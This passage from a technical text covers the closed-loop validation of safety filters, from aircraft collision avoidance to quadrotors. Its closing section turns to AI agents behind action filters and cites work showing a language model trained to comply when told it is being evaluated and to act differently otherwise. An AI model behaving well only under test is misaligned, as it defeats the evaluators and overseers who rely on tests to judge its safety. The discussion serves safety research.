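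Advice also has to be rare enough for pilots to trust it, so engineers count unnecessary alerts, reversals and other disruptive advice as well as near collisions. Tuning ACAS X to balance these aims took 15 months of repeated simulation and adjustment.

Regulators accepted the risk ratio internationally as a safety metric. By 2005 the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had accepted a common framework for such safety analyses, and Kuchar (2005) used it to assess TCAS on Global Hawk, a large military drone. But regulators required more than a good risk ratio in simulation.

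During the development of the ACAS X version for airliners, the team checked its simulations by flying 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its models. These flights could not have shown how safe the system was. Even if the encounters had been random, 279 without a near-collision would only rule out a risk above about 1% per encounter. Airline pilots then flew with the system in normal traffic for nine months, which led to changes in its alerts and its tracking of other aircraft.

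Regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions reviewed the results in two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. Others in the field often repeated the evaluation independently. The resulting standards contain the decision logic, as pseudocode for TCAS and program code for ACAS X, so each manufacturer has to implement the same logic that was tested in simulation. The FAA and its European counterpart then approve the equipment and its installation in each type of aircraft, and issue rules for pilots and controllers. For example, pilots must give TCAS advice priority over a controller's instructions.

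Evaluation continues after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory to manoeuvre, it also broadcasts the advisory and information about the other aircraft. Regulators and researchers collect these messages to find problems that the simulated encounters missed. Such records showed how often TCAS raised unnecessary alerts in normal traffic, and the developers of ACAS X used them to greatly reduce those alerts.

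## Collecting data from the filtered policy and revalidating the filter

When a filter fails its closed-loop test, the best data for repairing it come from the states in which it failed. The best-known method for collecting such data comes from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert such as a human driver. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why recordings of the expert alone are not enough and proposes an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation).

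Suppose a policy has learned from an expert's recorded drives and picks the wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the recorded states. One mistake can take the car to a place where the expert never drove, and there the policy may get every later action wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of the episode's $T$ steps and can lead to wrong actions in up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 500 steps, that is 250 mistakes, or half the episode. If the policy had the same error rate in the states it visits, the expected number would be $T\epsilon$, or 0.5.

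DAgger gets close to the lower figure by repeating three steps. The policy drives, the expert gives the right action for every state the policy visited, and the engineer retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. In early rounds the expert can share control, so that a half-trained policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that did best on validation data.

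The linear growth depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. The full bound on the extra cost is roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an open road, the expert corrects a small swerve within a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the car is already too fast to stop before a wall, the expert can't help, and $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the episode, which makes the bound no better than $T^2\epsilon$.

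### Blocked actions leave no data

An expert can judge any state that the policy visited, but a machine responds only to the action it executes. When a filter replaces a proposed action, the log records what the replacement did, but not what the proposed action would have done.

Data collected with the filter running exposes excessive optimism in the filter's model more readily than excessive caution. If the model is too optimistic, the filter allows actions that it should have blocked, and their outcomes appear in the log. Suppose the model predicts that a car can brake at 6 m/s². If the car can only brake at 5 m/s², the error appears in the log the first time the filter brakes hard. If the car could brake at 8 m/s², the error would never appear, because the filter never requests more than 6. The filter would keep braking too early, however much data the engineer collected with it.

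In simulation, the engineer can save the state at a blocked step and run a second copy that takes the proposed action and then the backup manoeuvre. If the copy stays safe, the block was unnecessary. This test needs a simulator more accurate than the filter's model. On hardware, the engineer can move the limit instead, for example by setting the wall 10 m closer in the filter than it is. At 20 m/s, the car with the weak brakes then overshoots the imaginary wall by 3.7 m but stops before the real one.

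Data from a filtered policy can also lack independent variation in the action. When the filter holds a one-dimensional action exactly at its constraint, the executed action is a fixed function of the state. The same weak excitation ruined the quadrotor models, and here it occurs at the edge, where the model matters most. Even a log with thousands of near-active steps may not show how the action affects the system there.

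### What to collect

The filtered policy produces near-active steps quickly. If it spends half its time near the edge, a single 500-step episode contains 250 such steps, compared with ten in the 100,000-step log of careful driving discussed earlier. Steps within an episode are not independent, so many short episodes are better than a few long ones. Older data are also worth keeping. *FAITH* stores past steps, including violations and near misses, in a large buffer so that the filter doesn't forget dangerous states once the policy has learned to avoid them.

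A filter relies on its backup controller, but a good policy rarely triggers it, so the log contains few examples of backup manoeuvres. During training, the method in *FAITH* therefore lets the backup controller control the system some of the time and uses those runs to train the filter but not the task policy. When the researchers replaced these runs with ordinary filtered ones, the average share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 84% in a simulation of a moving mass and to 98% in one of a circling car. The moving-mass results varied widely between training runs, consistent with two runs near 100% and one near 52%, so leaving out the backup data may do no harm in most runs but a lot in one.

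To learn what an action does, the engineer has to try different actions in similar states. Near the edge of the safe region, the engineer can vary them only in the cautious direction, such as by braking earlier or harder than the filter requires, but this is often enough. For example, if the car brakes fully at 20 m/s from 60 m away, it stops after 40 m, with 20 m to spare, and the log now contains the true braking limit. Adding random noise to the policy's proposals also works if the filter runs with a wider margin during collection and the noise is large enough to remain after the filter's corrections.

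### Better excitation against a wider margin

After a coverage failure, the quickest repair is to keep the model and recalibrate the margin on the new policy's data. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron compared this with two ways of refitting the model. They used the quadrotor hovering tasks and the policies whose actions were furthest from the collection policy's.

Recalibration restored coverage, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. A wide margin is a problem because the actuators have to be strong enough to enforce it. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron measure this with an authority ratio,

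$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i |a_i|\,\frac{u_i^{\max}-u_i^{\min}}{2},$$

where $\rho$ is the margin, $a_i$ is the effect of the $i$-th motor command on the predicted barrier value, and the fraction is half that command's range. The sum is the largest change in the barrier that the actuators can produce in one step, starting from the middle of their range. With the recalibrated margins, the ratio for the altitude limits fell to 0.71 on one of the two tasks and 1.9 on the other. At 0.71, even full actuation from mid-range can't make up the margin in one step, so the filter often has to relax its constraint.

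A ratio below 2 is treated as a warning, though that threshold is only a rule of thumb. The filter worked on the task where a robot circles inside a square, which had a ratio of 1.38, and failed on the corridor task, which had a ratio of 0.91. The check needs only the model and the calibration data, so it can rule out a hopeless margin before any training.

Increasing the noise during data collection from 0.02 to 0.3 worked better. The error in the estimated motor effects fell to 0.1% on the 2D quadrotor and to between −25% and +12% on the 3D one, where the estimate for one motor had previously been off by more than 300%. The margins even shrank on the 2D quadrotor. Median coverage on the trained policies rose to between 88% and 96% across all four quadrotor tasks, and repeating the collection with two other random seeds gave similar results.

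Coverage was still poor in some cases, which the medians don't show. For the most extreme 2D policies, it ranged from 18% to 96% after the repair. Strong noise also made quadrotors more likely to lose control during collection, so this kind of experiment should be run in simulation or with a generous safety margin.

A model fitted to the distant policy's own episodes reached 96% coverage on other episodes of that policy. This is a reasonable repair if the policy is final. But if the model was fitted without added noise, it may again be accurate only near one policy's actions, and it could fail on the next policy.

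The braking car shows the same choice in metres. Its filter underestimates the stopping distance by $v^2/60$, which is 6.7 m at 20 m/s and 15 m at 30 m/s. The engineer can widen the margin to one of these values, or change the braking figure in the model from 6 to 5 m/s² and keep the 3 m margin. The table shows where the car stops:

| Speed | Margin of 6.7 m | Margin of 15 m | Corrected model, margin of 3 m |
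|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 5.6 m short of the wall | 13.9 m short | 3 m short |
| 20 m/s | just before the wall | 8.3 m short | 3 m short |
| 30 m/s | hits at 9.1 m/s | just before the wall | 3 m short |

A margin of 6.7 m fails above 20 m/s. A margin of 15 m is safe up to 30 m/s, but it would keep the car uselessly far away during walking-pace manoeuvres near a loading bay. The corrected model leaves the same 3 m margin at every speed, which is again available to cover errors nobody has found yet.

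Recalibrating the margin on single-step errors would make this car's crash worse. At 20 m/s and ten steps per second, the largest single-step error is 0.33 m, so the margin would shrink from 3 m to 0.33 m and the car would hit the wall at about 8 m/s instead of 6 m/s. The engineer has to calibrate on the error accumulated over the whole stop.

### Demonstrations for a policy behind a filter

Sometimes the policy needs new data rather than the filter. A correction can leave the system in a safe state from which the policy can no longer complete its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* reports this for a robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer with an obstacle in the way. Without a filter, two existing robot models trained on direct demonstrations collided in every run. With the filter, they never collided, but they completed the task safely in only 5% to 40% of runs.

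The researchers then changed what the demonstrations showed but kept their number at 200. Safe success rose to between 65% and 75% with demonstrations in which people completed the task along varied paths with no obstacle. It reached 75% to 90% with demonstrations in which people steered around an obstacle in several ways. Replacing 150 demonstrations with 50 varied ones still gave 50% to 60% for one of the models on the sponge task, compared with 5% for direct demonstrations.

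Unlike DAgger, this method never runs the policy to find out which states it visits. The engineer has to guess where the filter will push the robot and record demonstrations there. The paper proves that adding these demonstrations brings the training distribution closer to the deployed distribution if they are closer to it than the existing data are. That condition is plausible for paths around an obstacle, but checking it requires running the filtered policy.

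Policies trained on varied demonstrations still needed the filter. With it off, they avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs in familiar settings and 35% to 50% in unfamiliar ones. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so even with no collisions in 20 runs with the filter on, the collision risk could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

Castañeda and colleagues instead build a filter that keeps the system within the states its safe demonstrations cover. This avoids the need for new data, but it prevents the policy from finding better behaviour outside those states.

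### The margin and the policy depend on each other

Suppose the engineer has a good model and calibrates a new margin on fresh episodes. Installing that margin changes when the filter intervenes, which changes the states the system visits and therefore the margin it needs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In their example, the distance a car keeps from a pedestrian's predicted path should depend on how far the pedestrian strays from that path, but the pedestrian reacts to how the car drives.

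One response is to repeat the data collection and revalidation until the margin stops changing. The margin may never settle, and even if it does, the intermediate margins have no guarantee. Another response is to run fresh certification tests for each margin. This requires no theory of how the margins affect the system, but it can detect a bad margin only by running the system with it. On hardware, an engineer may want some assurance beforehand.

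### An update with a shift budget

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues provide this assurance for barrier filters by limiting how much a change of margin can increase the model's error. In each round of their method, the engineer runs episodes with the current margin $r$, records the largest model error in each episode, and computes a high quantile $q$ of these errors. This quantile would be a valid margin for the current filter, but the errors may be larger with a new margin $r'$.

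Assume that, from the same starting state, changing the margin from $r$ to $r'$ changes an episode's largest error by at most $\kappa\,|r'-r|$. (Here $\kappa$ is a sensitivity, not the scale that multiplied the margin in the certification tests.) The new margin is then wide enough if

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r'-r|.$$

The last term is the shift budget, an allowance for errors that the change itself may cause. The smallest margin that satisfies the condition makes the two sides equal. If $q$ is at least $r$, the margin has to grow, so $|r'-r| = r'-r$. If $q$ is smaller, the margin can shrink and $|r'-r| = r-r'$. Solving each case for $r'$ gives

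$$r' = \frac{q-\kappa r}{1-\kappa}\ \text{ if } q \ge r, \qquad r' = \frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}\ \text{ if } q < r.$$

**With $\kappa = 0.2$.** Suppose the current margin is 1.0 and the new episodes need only 0.8. Moving straight to 0.8 could raise the errors by $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so 0.8 might be too small. The update gives

$$r' = \frac{0.8 + 0.2 \times 1.0}{1.2} \approx 0.833.$$

If the current margin is 0.8 and the episodes need 1.0, the update goes slightly beyond 1.0:

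$$r' = \frac{1.0 - 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.8} = 1.05.$$

The margin grew by 0.25, the errors may grow by a fifth of that, or 0.05, and 1.05 covers them exactly.

The formula requires $\kappa$ to be below 1, because otherwise the errors may grow as fast as the margin. This happened in the one-dimensional example where calibration made a safe system unsafe. In that example, each extra unit of margin adds a unit to the action, and the model error is at least twice the action, so a larger margin never covers the error.

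**When the margins settle.** Each update is valid for any $\kappa$ below 1, but the proof that the margins converge needs $\kappa < 1/3$. After each round, the distance from the ideal margin is at most the previous distance multiplied by

$$\frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa},$$

plus an error from estimating $q$ with finite data. The factor is 0.5 for $\kappa = 0.2$ and 0.86 for $\kappa = 0.3$, and it reaches 1 at $\kappa = 1/3$. If the estimation error in each round is at most $C$, the margin ends up within $C/(1-3\kappa)$ of the ideal one. That is $2.5\,C$ for $\kappa = 0.2$ and $10\,C$ for $\kappa = 0.3$, so a sensitive system needs much more data.

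The quantile also has to be stricter than in ordinary conformal calibration, because the guarantee should hold for the particular dataset the engineer collected. With $n$ episodes, a target miss rate $\alpha$ and a probability $\delta$ of an unlucky dataset, the method replaces $\alpha$ with

$$\bar{\alpha} = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $\alpha = 10\%$, $\delta = 5\%$ and 200 episodes, $\bar{\alpha}$ is 1.3%, and the threshold is the 198th smallest of the 200 errors. With fewer than 150 episodes, $\bar{\alpha}$ isn't positive and the method can't start. The value of $\delta$ applies to each round separately, so over 20 rounds the chances of an unlucky dataset can add up to 100%. An engineer who wants every round to be valid has to choose a smaller $\delta$ and collect more episodes.

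In the simulated maze with 17 obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran 20 rounds with $\kappa = 0.3$ and those settings. The margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within roughly two rounds and stayed there. It covered 99.8% of episodes, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating each round without a shift budget covered 87%. All the calibrated margins kept every run safe, so the higher coverage did not improve safety in the maze. The margin also converged on the inverted pendulum, where the aim was stability.

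The main weakness is that the sensitivity $\kappa$ is hard to bound tightly. To prove a value for it, the engineer has to bound how far two runs with slightly different actions can drift apart, and that bound grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If small differences can double every second, ten more seconds multiply the bound by about a thousand. A proven $\kappa$ below 1/3 is therefore realistic only for short episodes or very well-behaved systems. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow the engineer to estimate the sensitivity from data instead, which gives a guarantee with somewhat lower confidence, but picking a convenient value by hand loses the guarantee.

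The first margin can be invalid, but then the first round of episodes isn't guaranteed to be safe. The 2025 study requires a valid first margin and suggests one wide enough to work for any policy, but some systems can't enforce a margin that wide.

### Margins that adapt during operation

A filter can also adjust its margin after every step. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give the basic rule. The method starts with a target miss rate $\alpha$ and keeps a working value $\alpha_t$, which determines the quantile used at step $t$. After each step it sets

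$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, so the next margin is wider. A run of covered steps slowly narrows it again.

Whatever process produces the data, the miss rate over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

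This guarantee holds even when the filter itself changes the data, but it is tight only over long runs. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 5\%$ and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound on the deviation from the target miss rate is $191/T$. In a 500-step episode, it allows a miss rate of up to 43%. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 steps, or about half an hour at ten steps per second.

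Like ordinary conformal calibration, the rule doesn't control where the misses happen, so they could all fall near the edge. The proof also relies on an infinite margin whenever $\alpha_t$ falls below zero. This makes sense for a forecast, such as Gibbs and Candès's predictions of stock market volatility, but no actuator can enforce an infinite margin.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron apply the idea directly to the margin, raising it by $0.95\,\gamma$ after each miss and lowering it by $0.05\,\gamma$ after each covered step, so 19 covered steps cancel one miss. They use this rule only during training and freeze the margin before certification.

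The evidence for adapting during operation is mixed. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, an adaptive filter kept 94.3% of 2,400 simulated drives safe, compared with 88.9% for the same filter with its fixed calibrated margin. But in a smaller comparison of 180 test drives, a fixed margin chosen on separate development drives kept 162 safe, while three adaptive rules kept 156 to 158 safe, a difference that could be chance. A filter with no calibrated margin did best in the larger comparison, keeping 99.0% of drives safe. It limited how much of its remaining distance the car could use up per step, and checked this limit under eight combinations of vehicle mass, slope and engine strength.

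### Moving gradually to a new policy

Conformal policy control, from Prinster and colleagues, caps how far a new policy departs from a safe old one, so it changes the policy instead of the margin. It sets the cap using data from the old policy, without running the new one.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has a slow and a fast setting. The old policy chose the fast setting on 10% of 1,000 trips. The robot had 4 collisions on the 100 fast trips and none on the 900 slow ones. A new policy would choose the fast setting on 90% of trips, and the operator accepts a collision risk of 1%.

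The method deploys each setting with a probability proportional to

$$\min\bigl(\pi_{\text{new}},\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{old}}\bigr),$$

and raises the cap $\beta$ step by step from a very small value. At $\beta = 1/4$, the two terms are $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ for fast and 0.1 for slow, so the robot drives fast on 20% of trips. Each recorded fast trip now counts double, which gives an estimated risk of 0.8%. The method adds one imaginary collision with the largest weight as a precaution, and this brings the estimate to just under 1%. Any higher cap would exceed the limit, so the search stops there.

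The search tests policies from cautious to aggressive and stops at the first failure, which avoids the bias of testing many policies and picking the best-looking one. The guarantee allows a small excess over 1%, whose size depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one recorded trip were different. The guarantee also holds only on average over trips and datasets, so one kind of trip can be much riskier than the rest.

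The example works because the robot chooses its setting once per trip, before its actions can affect the conditions. A policy that chooses a new action ten times a second affects the conditions for its later choices, so for a safety filter the method seems most useful for decisions at the start of an episode, such as setting a speed limit or choosing which of two tested policies to run. If the mix of trips changes, the cap needs to be recalibrated.

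### Changes that require a new test

A closed-loop result applies to a policy, a filter, a machine and a distribution of episodes. The engineer needs fresh validation after a change to any of these:

- the policy's weights, even after a short extra training run
- the filter's model, margin, constraints, backup, planning horizon or solver settings
- the machine, including its payload, actuators, sensors and computer
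- the task, the starting states, or the people and machines nearby

Even small changes to the system can make a filtered policy unsafe. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron delayed the actions on CartPole by a single step, as a slower computer might. Their filtered SAC policies, which had been perfectly safe without the delay, then broke a protected constraint in 93% of balancing episodes and 100% of tracking episodes. In another test, they made the 3D quadrotor 5% heavier but left its thrust commands scaled for the normal weight, and it broke the altitude limit in every episode. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of that margin.

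A better model of the original machine would not have helped. Replacing the filter's learned model with the benchmark's own physical model, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, left the results under both changes nearly unchanged. A filter repaired on data from the old machine therefore still needs to be tested on the new one.

A software release that should not change the filter's decisions, such as one that only changes the logging format, does not need full revalidation. The engineer can replay recorded inputs and compare the executed actions, then rerun some closed-loop episodes with the same seeds and check the timing. Any unexplained difference means that the filter has changed and needs a new test.

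### Keeping repair data out of the test

Once an engineer has used a failed episode to adjust the model or the margin, that episode can no longer count as test evidence, so it can't be included in the count for a risk bound. It is still useful as a regression test that every later version has to pass.

The safest arrangement is to divide the random seeds before the first run into blocks for fitting, calibration, choosing between versions and final tests. Related episodes have to stay in the same block. For example, if the engineer saves a near-active state from a test episode and starts new training runs from it, the training data contain part of the test. The validation data that DAgger uses to pick its best policy also can't be reused for the final test, because the chosen policy's score on those data is partly luck.

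Repeated repairs also raise the chance of passing by luck, even when every test uses fresh episodes, just as retesting with ever wider margins does. A simple solution is to halve the permitted error probability each time, allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5% however many attempts there are.

This requires few extra episodes. Ruling out a failure risk above 5% takes 72 episodes without a failure on the first attempt, 86 on the second, 99 on the third and 194 on the tenth.

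## When a passed closed-loop test holds in deployment

A certificate from a closed-loop test bounds the risk only for episodes that arise in the same way as the test episodes. The bound applies to

$$R = \Pr(U \mid \pi,\, \phi,\, p_0,\, E),$$

where $U$ is the unsafe event, $\pi$ the policy, $\phi$ the filter, $p_0$ the distribution of starting states, and $E$ the environment, including the machine, its disturbances and its task. If any of these differs in deployment, the bound may be wrong even though the statistics were right. For AI agents, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate as a bound together with its assumptions and its scope. The scope names the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of the agents, and the certificate does not transfer to other ones.

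A certificate for one policy does not cover another policy that uses the same filter. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested 20 quadrotor policies from each of three training methods. All 20 policies trained with SAC through the filter received a certificate, compared with 15 of the 20 trained with SAC without the filter and 8 of the 20 trained with PPO through the filter.

The starting states can be a much narrower set than they seem. A 3D quadrotor has 12 state variables. If each starts in the central half of its permitted range, as in Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's tests, the starting states fill at most $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02%, of the states within the limits. They probably don't include a launch by hand at a steep tilt.

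Episode length also matters. Suppose a test flight lasts 20 seconds and a delivery takes ten minutes, as long as 30 test flights. If each 20-second stretch had an independent 5% risk, the risk for the whole delivery would be $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%.

### A quadrotor 5% heavier

The environment can change without any change to the software. A 3D quadrotor, for example, broke its altitude limit in every episode once it was 5% heavier. The filter had an exact physical model of the normal quadrotor, but this did not help because the extra weight lengthens the stopping distance. At full thrust, which is 110% of the normal weight, a normal quadrotor can slow its descent at 10% of gravitational acceleration, or 0.98 m/s². The heavier one can slow at only $(110-105)/105 = 4.8\%$, or 0.47 m/s². If it sinks at 1 m/s, it needs 1.07 m to stop instead of 0.51 m. The filter's model gives the shorter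 distance, so the filter reacts too late.

By contrast, a constant downward force of 3% of the weight caused no unsafe episodes. Extra mass and a constant force are not quite the same, but both use up thrust, so the share of unsafe episodes seems to rise from 0% to 100% somewhere between a 3% and a 5% extra load. A test at the normal weight doesn't show how close that point is. The filter did help with the smaller load, since SAC policies without a filter were unsafe in 18% of hovering episodes and 69% of path-following episodes under the same 3% force.

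It is hard to guess which changes will matter. A one-step delay in the actions made CartPole unsafe in almost every episode but caused no unsafe episodes on the quadrotors. In one case, when the quadrotor was 5% lighter, replacing the filter's learned model with the better physical model reduced the share of unsafe hovering episodes from 26% to 4%.

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that engineers cannot confirm assumptions about a component's environment until that environment is fixed. The paper proposes monitors that check the assumptions while the system runs. For the quadrotor, a monitor could average the thrust command during steady hovering. At the normal weight, the average is in the middle of the range, and 5% extra weight moves it halfway to the upper limit. Engineers must also verify the monitor, because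 software between the sensor and the monitor can change the data's format and cause false alarms.

Other assumptions become outdated slowly. TCAS relies on assumptions about traffic density and aircraft performance that were appropriate in the 1990s. Katz and colleagues describe how it issued many unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, especially around busy airports. Even small changes to its rules need extensive analysis because their effects on collision risk are hard to predict.

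### Limits that the filter does not encode

On the 3D path-following task, all five SAC policies received a certificate with no margin, although they violated at least one limit on 12.6% of steps. The unsafe event covered only the minimum altitude, which is the only limit the filter protects on that task.

The certificate is correct, but a reader who sees only "certified at 5% risk" will probably assume it covers the whole machine. The risk of breaking some limit in an episode was at least 12.6%, because 12.6% of steps broke a limit and the episodes were of equal length. The binomial test works with any unsafe event defined in advance, so the engineer could have counted violations of every limit without running more episodes.

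Adding the missing limits to the filter only partly worked. With limits on pitch and yaw, violations fell from 12.6% to 8.1% of steps, and the return fell from 213 to 200. With limits on yaw and forward speed instead, 21% of episodes violated a limit the filter was supposed to enforce. A quadrotor has to tilt before it can change its forward speed, so the filter has little influence over that speed in a single control step.

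Handling these limits during training worked better. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron kept the filter and added a penalty whose weight adjusts during training to try to keep violations of any limit below 1% of steps. Violations of all limits then fell to 0.0% on both 3D tasks, and the return on path following was 204. However, a penalty controls violations only on average, and the certificates for these policies still counted only the limits that the filter protects.

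### A filter that looks one step ahead

A filter can also pass on one task and fail on another with the same robot. When the navigation robot had to circle inside a square, all ten policies trained through the filter were certified without any margin, and none had an unsafe episode even with delayed or biased actions. In the corridor, 26% of episodes with SAC policies were unsafe, and none of these policies could be certified at any margin up to eight times the calibrated one.

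When the robot faces along the corridor, neither pushing nor turning improves the barrier value one step ahead, so nothing prompts the filter to start the turn the robot needs. A wider margin only makes the filter relax the constraint more. The filter's model was not the problem, since the calibrated margins covered 97% to 99.9% of the residuals for this robot, even with policies that behaved very differently from the one that collected the data.

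The filter did help on this task, since SAC policies trained and run without it were unsafe in 67% of episodes. However, an adjustable penalty with no filter reduced that rate to 16%.

Looking further ahead should help. At each decision, Cinun and Hu's filter for a walking robot simulates the robot coming to a stop and checks its distance to 120 obstacle points at 20 future times. This works when stopping keeps the robot safe. In the corridor, the simulated manoeuvre would also have to include the turn.

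### Testing under a mixture of conditions

An engineer who expects conditions to vary can vary them in the test, as Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron did when they certified quadrotors under a mixture of normal conditions and five disturbances. With the calibrated margin, 19.3% of the mixed episodes on the 3D tasks were unsafe. Most of these were caused by one disturbance, extra mass, which occurs in one episode out of six and always makes the episode unsafe.

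Certification selected margins two to eight times as wide, and the share of unsafe episodes fell to 1.0%. The average return rose from 184 to 188 because fewer episodes failed. A wide enough margin therefore let the filter compensate for much of the extra weight, although an exact model of the normal quadrotor had not helped.

This is only a partial remedy, because the certificate averages over the conditions. With six equally likely conditions, a 5% limit on the average allows a 30% risk in one of them if the other five have no risk. An operator who always flies a certified 3D quadrotor with the extra weight faces a risk of up to 16%, not the 1.0%.

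A report should therefore list the failures for each condition. If condition $i$ has risk $r_i$ and makes up a share $w_i$ of deployment, the overall risk is

$$R = \sum_i w_i\,r_i.$$

If heavy flights have a 16% risk and the others have none, the overall risk is 2.7% when one flight in six is heavy and 8% when half are.

To show that the risk is below 5% in every condition, the engineer can run a separate binomial test for each of the six conditions and require the system to pass them all. This takes six times as many episodes, but the individual tests don't need a stricter error probability. If the risk is too high in some condition, the system has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing overall. A good system is more likely to fail by bad luck, though, because it has to pass six tests instead of one.

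Mixed tests can also show that widening the margin is not enough. On CartPole, no margin passed, because the delay alone made about a third of the mixed episodes unsafe. Mixed tests still cover only the conditions that someone thought to include.

### Simulation and hardware

All of Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's results come from simulation, and a pass in simulation shows only how the filter behaves in the simulator. There are usually too few real flights to show directly that the risk is low. For example, 30 flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5% per flight, at 95% confidence.

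Hardware trials are still worth running because they can show that the simulator is wrong. A single hover can reveal a 5% weight error that a million simulated flights at the normal weight would not reveal. It therefore makes sense to compare the hardware's delays, residuals and hover commands with the simulator's first, and then repeat the large simulated test with corrected values.

A proof about a filter has similar limits. Cinun and Hu prove that their filter keeps the robot safe in a simplified continuous-time model that includes the robot's position and heading but not its legs. On two real maps, the robot reached its goal in 73% and 77% of runs, within the range of their results on unfamiliar simulated maps. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how accurate the simulator is because the real and simulated maps differed.

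### AI agents behind a filter

An engineer can list and vary most of the physical conditions that affect a drone. This is much harder for an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running programs, editing files or using websites. The agent's next action can depend on anything it has read, including signs that it is in a test. A filter can check each action before it runs. The one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

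Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that behavioural tests alone cannot certify such a system for deployment. The argument has three premises:

- The evaluator runs a fixed test and sees only the transcripts.
- Deployment includes situations that the test never reaches.
- Nothing rules out a policy that acts differently in those situations.

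A closed-loop test cannot distinguish a safe policy from one that behaves identically wherever the test can reach but causes harm elsewhere. Both policies produce the same distribution of transcripts, so they pass equally often, regardless of the number of episodes or how they are scored. A filter may block the harmful actions, but the test provides no evidence that it will.

If the test reaches the critical situations with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per episode, detecting the difference takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ episodes. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ as the number of episodes needed to reach such a situation at least once with probability $1-\eta$. For a 95% chance, this is roughly $3/\varepsilon$, or about 30,000 episodes for a situation that arises once in 10,000. Detecting the difference takes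 more episodes if the policy fails in that situation only some of the time.

A situation this rare adds at most 0.01% to the risk if it is equally rare in deployment, but it becomes a serious problem if it is common there. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers rarely tested in snow, but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. A clean test result provides almost no information about that owner's risk.

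Falsification may not find these situations any faster, because when a policy changes its behaviour abruptly, the robustness score doesn't fall as the search gets closer to one. In the worst case that Srivastava analyses, each query has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of finding a critical situation, regardless of the search strategy.

These worst-case arguments do not show that any particular agent behaves this way. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that such behavior is possible, using a small language model trained to comply when the prompt announces an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. A difference between test and deployment behavior could also come from ordinary fragility, as with the heavier quadrotor. Testing only under the evaluation's conditions cannot distinguish the two causes.

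Liu uses the term "bridge assumptions" for the assumptions that would close the gap. One option is to test more of the situations that occur in deployment. OpenAI does this with Deployment Simulation, in which a new model continues conversations from an earlier deployment. OpenAI used it to predict how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 undesired behaviours in use. However, the starting conversations come from an older model, so they may not include situations that the new model would create.

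Targeted tests can also make each episode more informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a test that an unsafe system fails 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails 10% of the time. Passing this test once is as much evidence of safety as getting through about 4,400 prompts without a failure on an ordinary benchmark, where the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000. However, the evaluator has to know these failure rates, and the result applies only to the kind of failure the test was built to provoke.

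Another option is to restrict what the system can do regardless of the situation, for example by cutting off its network access. This works like the speed limiter in the yard, which kept every policy away from the failing states. It is probably the most dependable option where the task allows it, because it does not require knowing how the policy will behave.

The evaluator can also use a probe that reads the model's internal activity to detect when the model has entered a critical situation. In Srivastava's analysis, if the probe is right 90% of the time in both critical and ordinary situations, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence. But this analysis also lets the evaluator use samples from deployment, which are not available before release.

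### When the test itself causes harm

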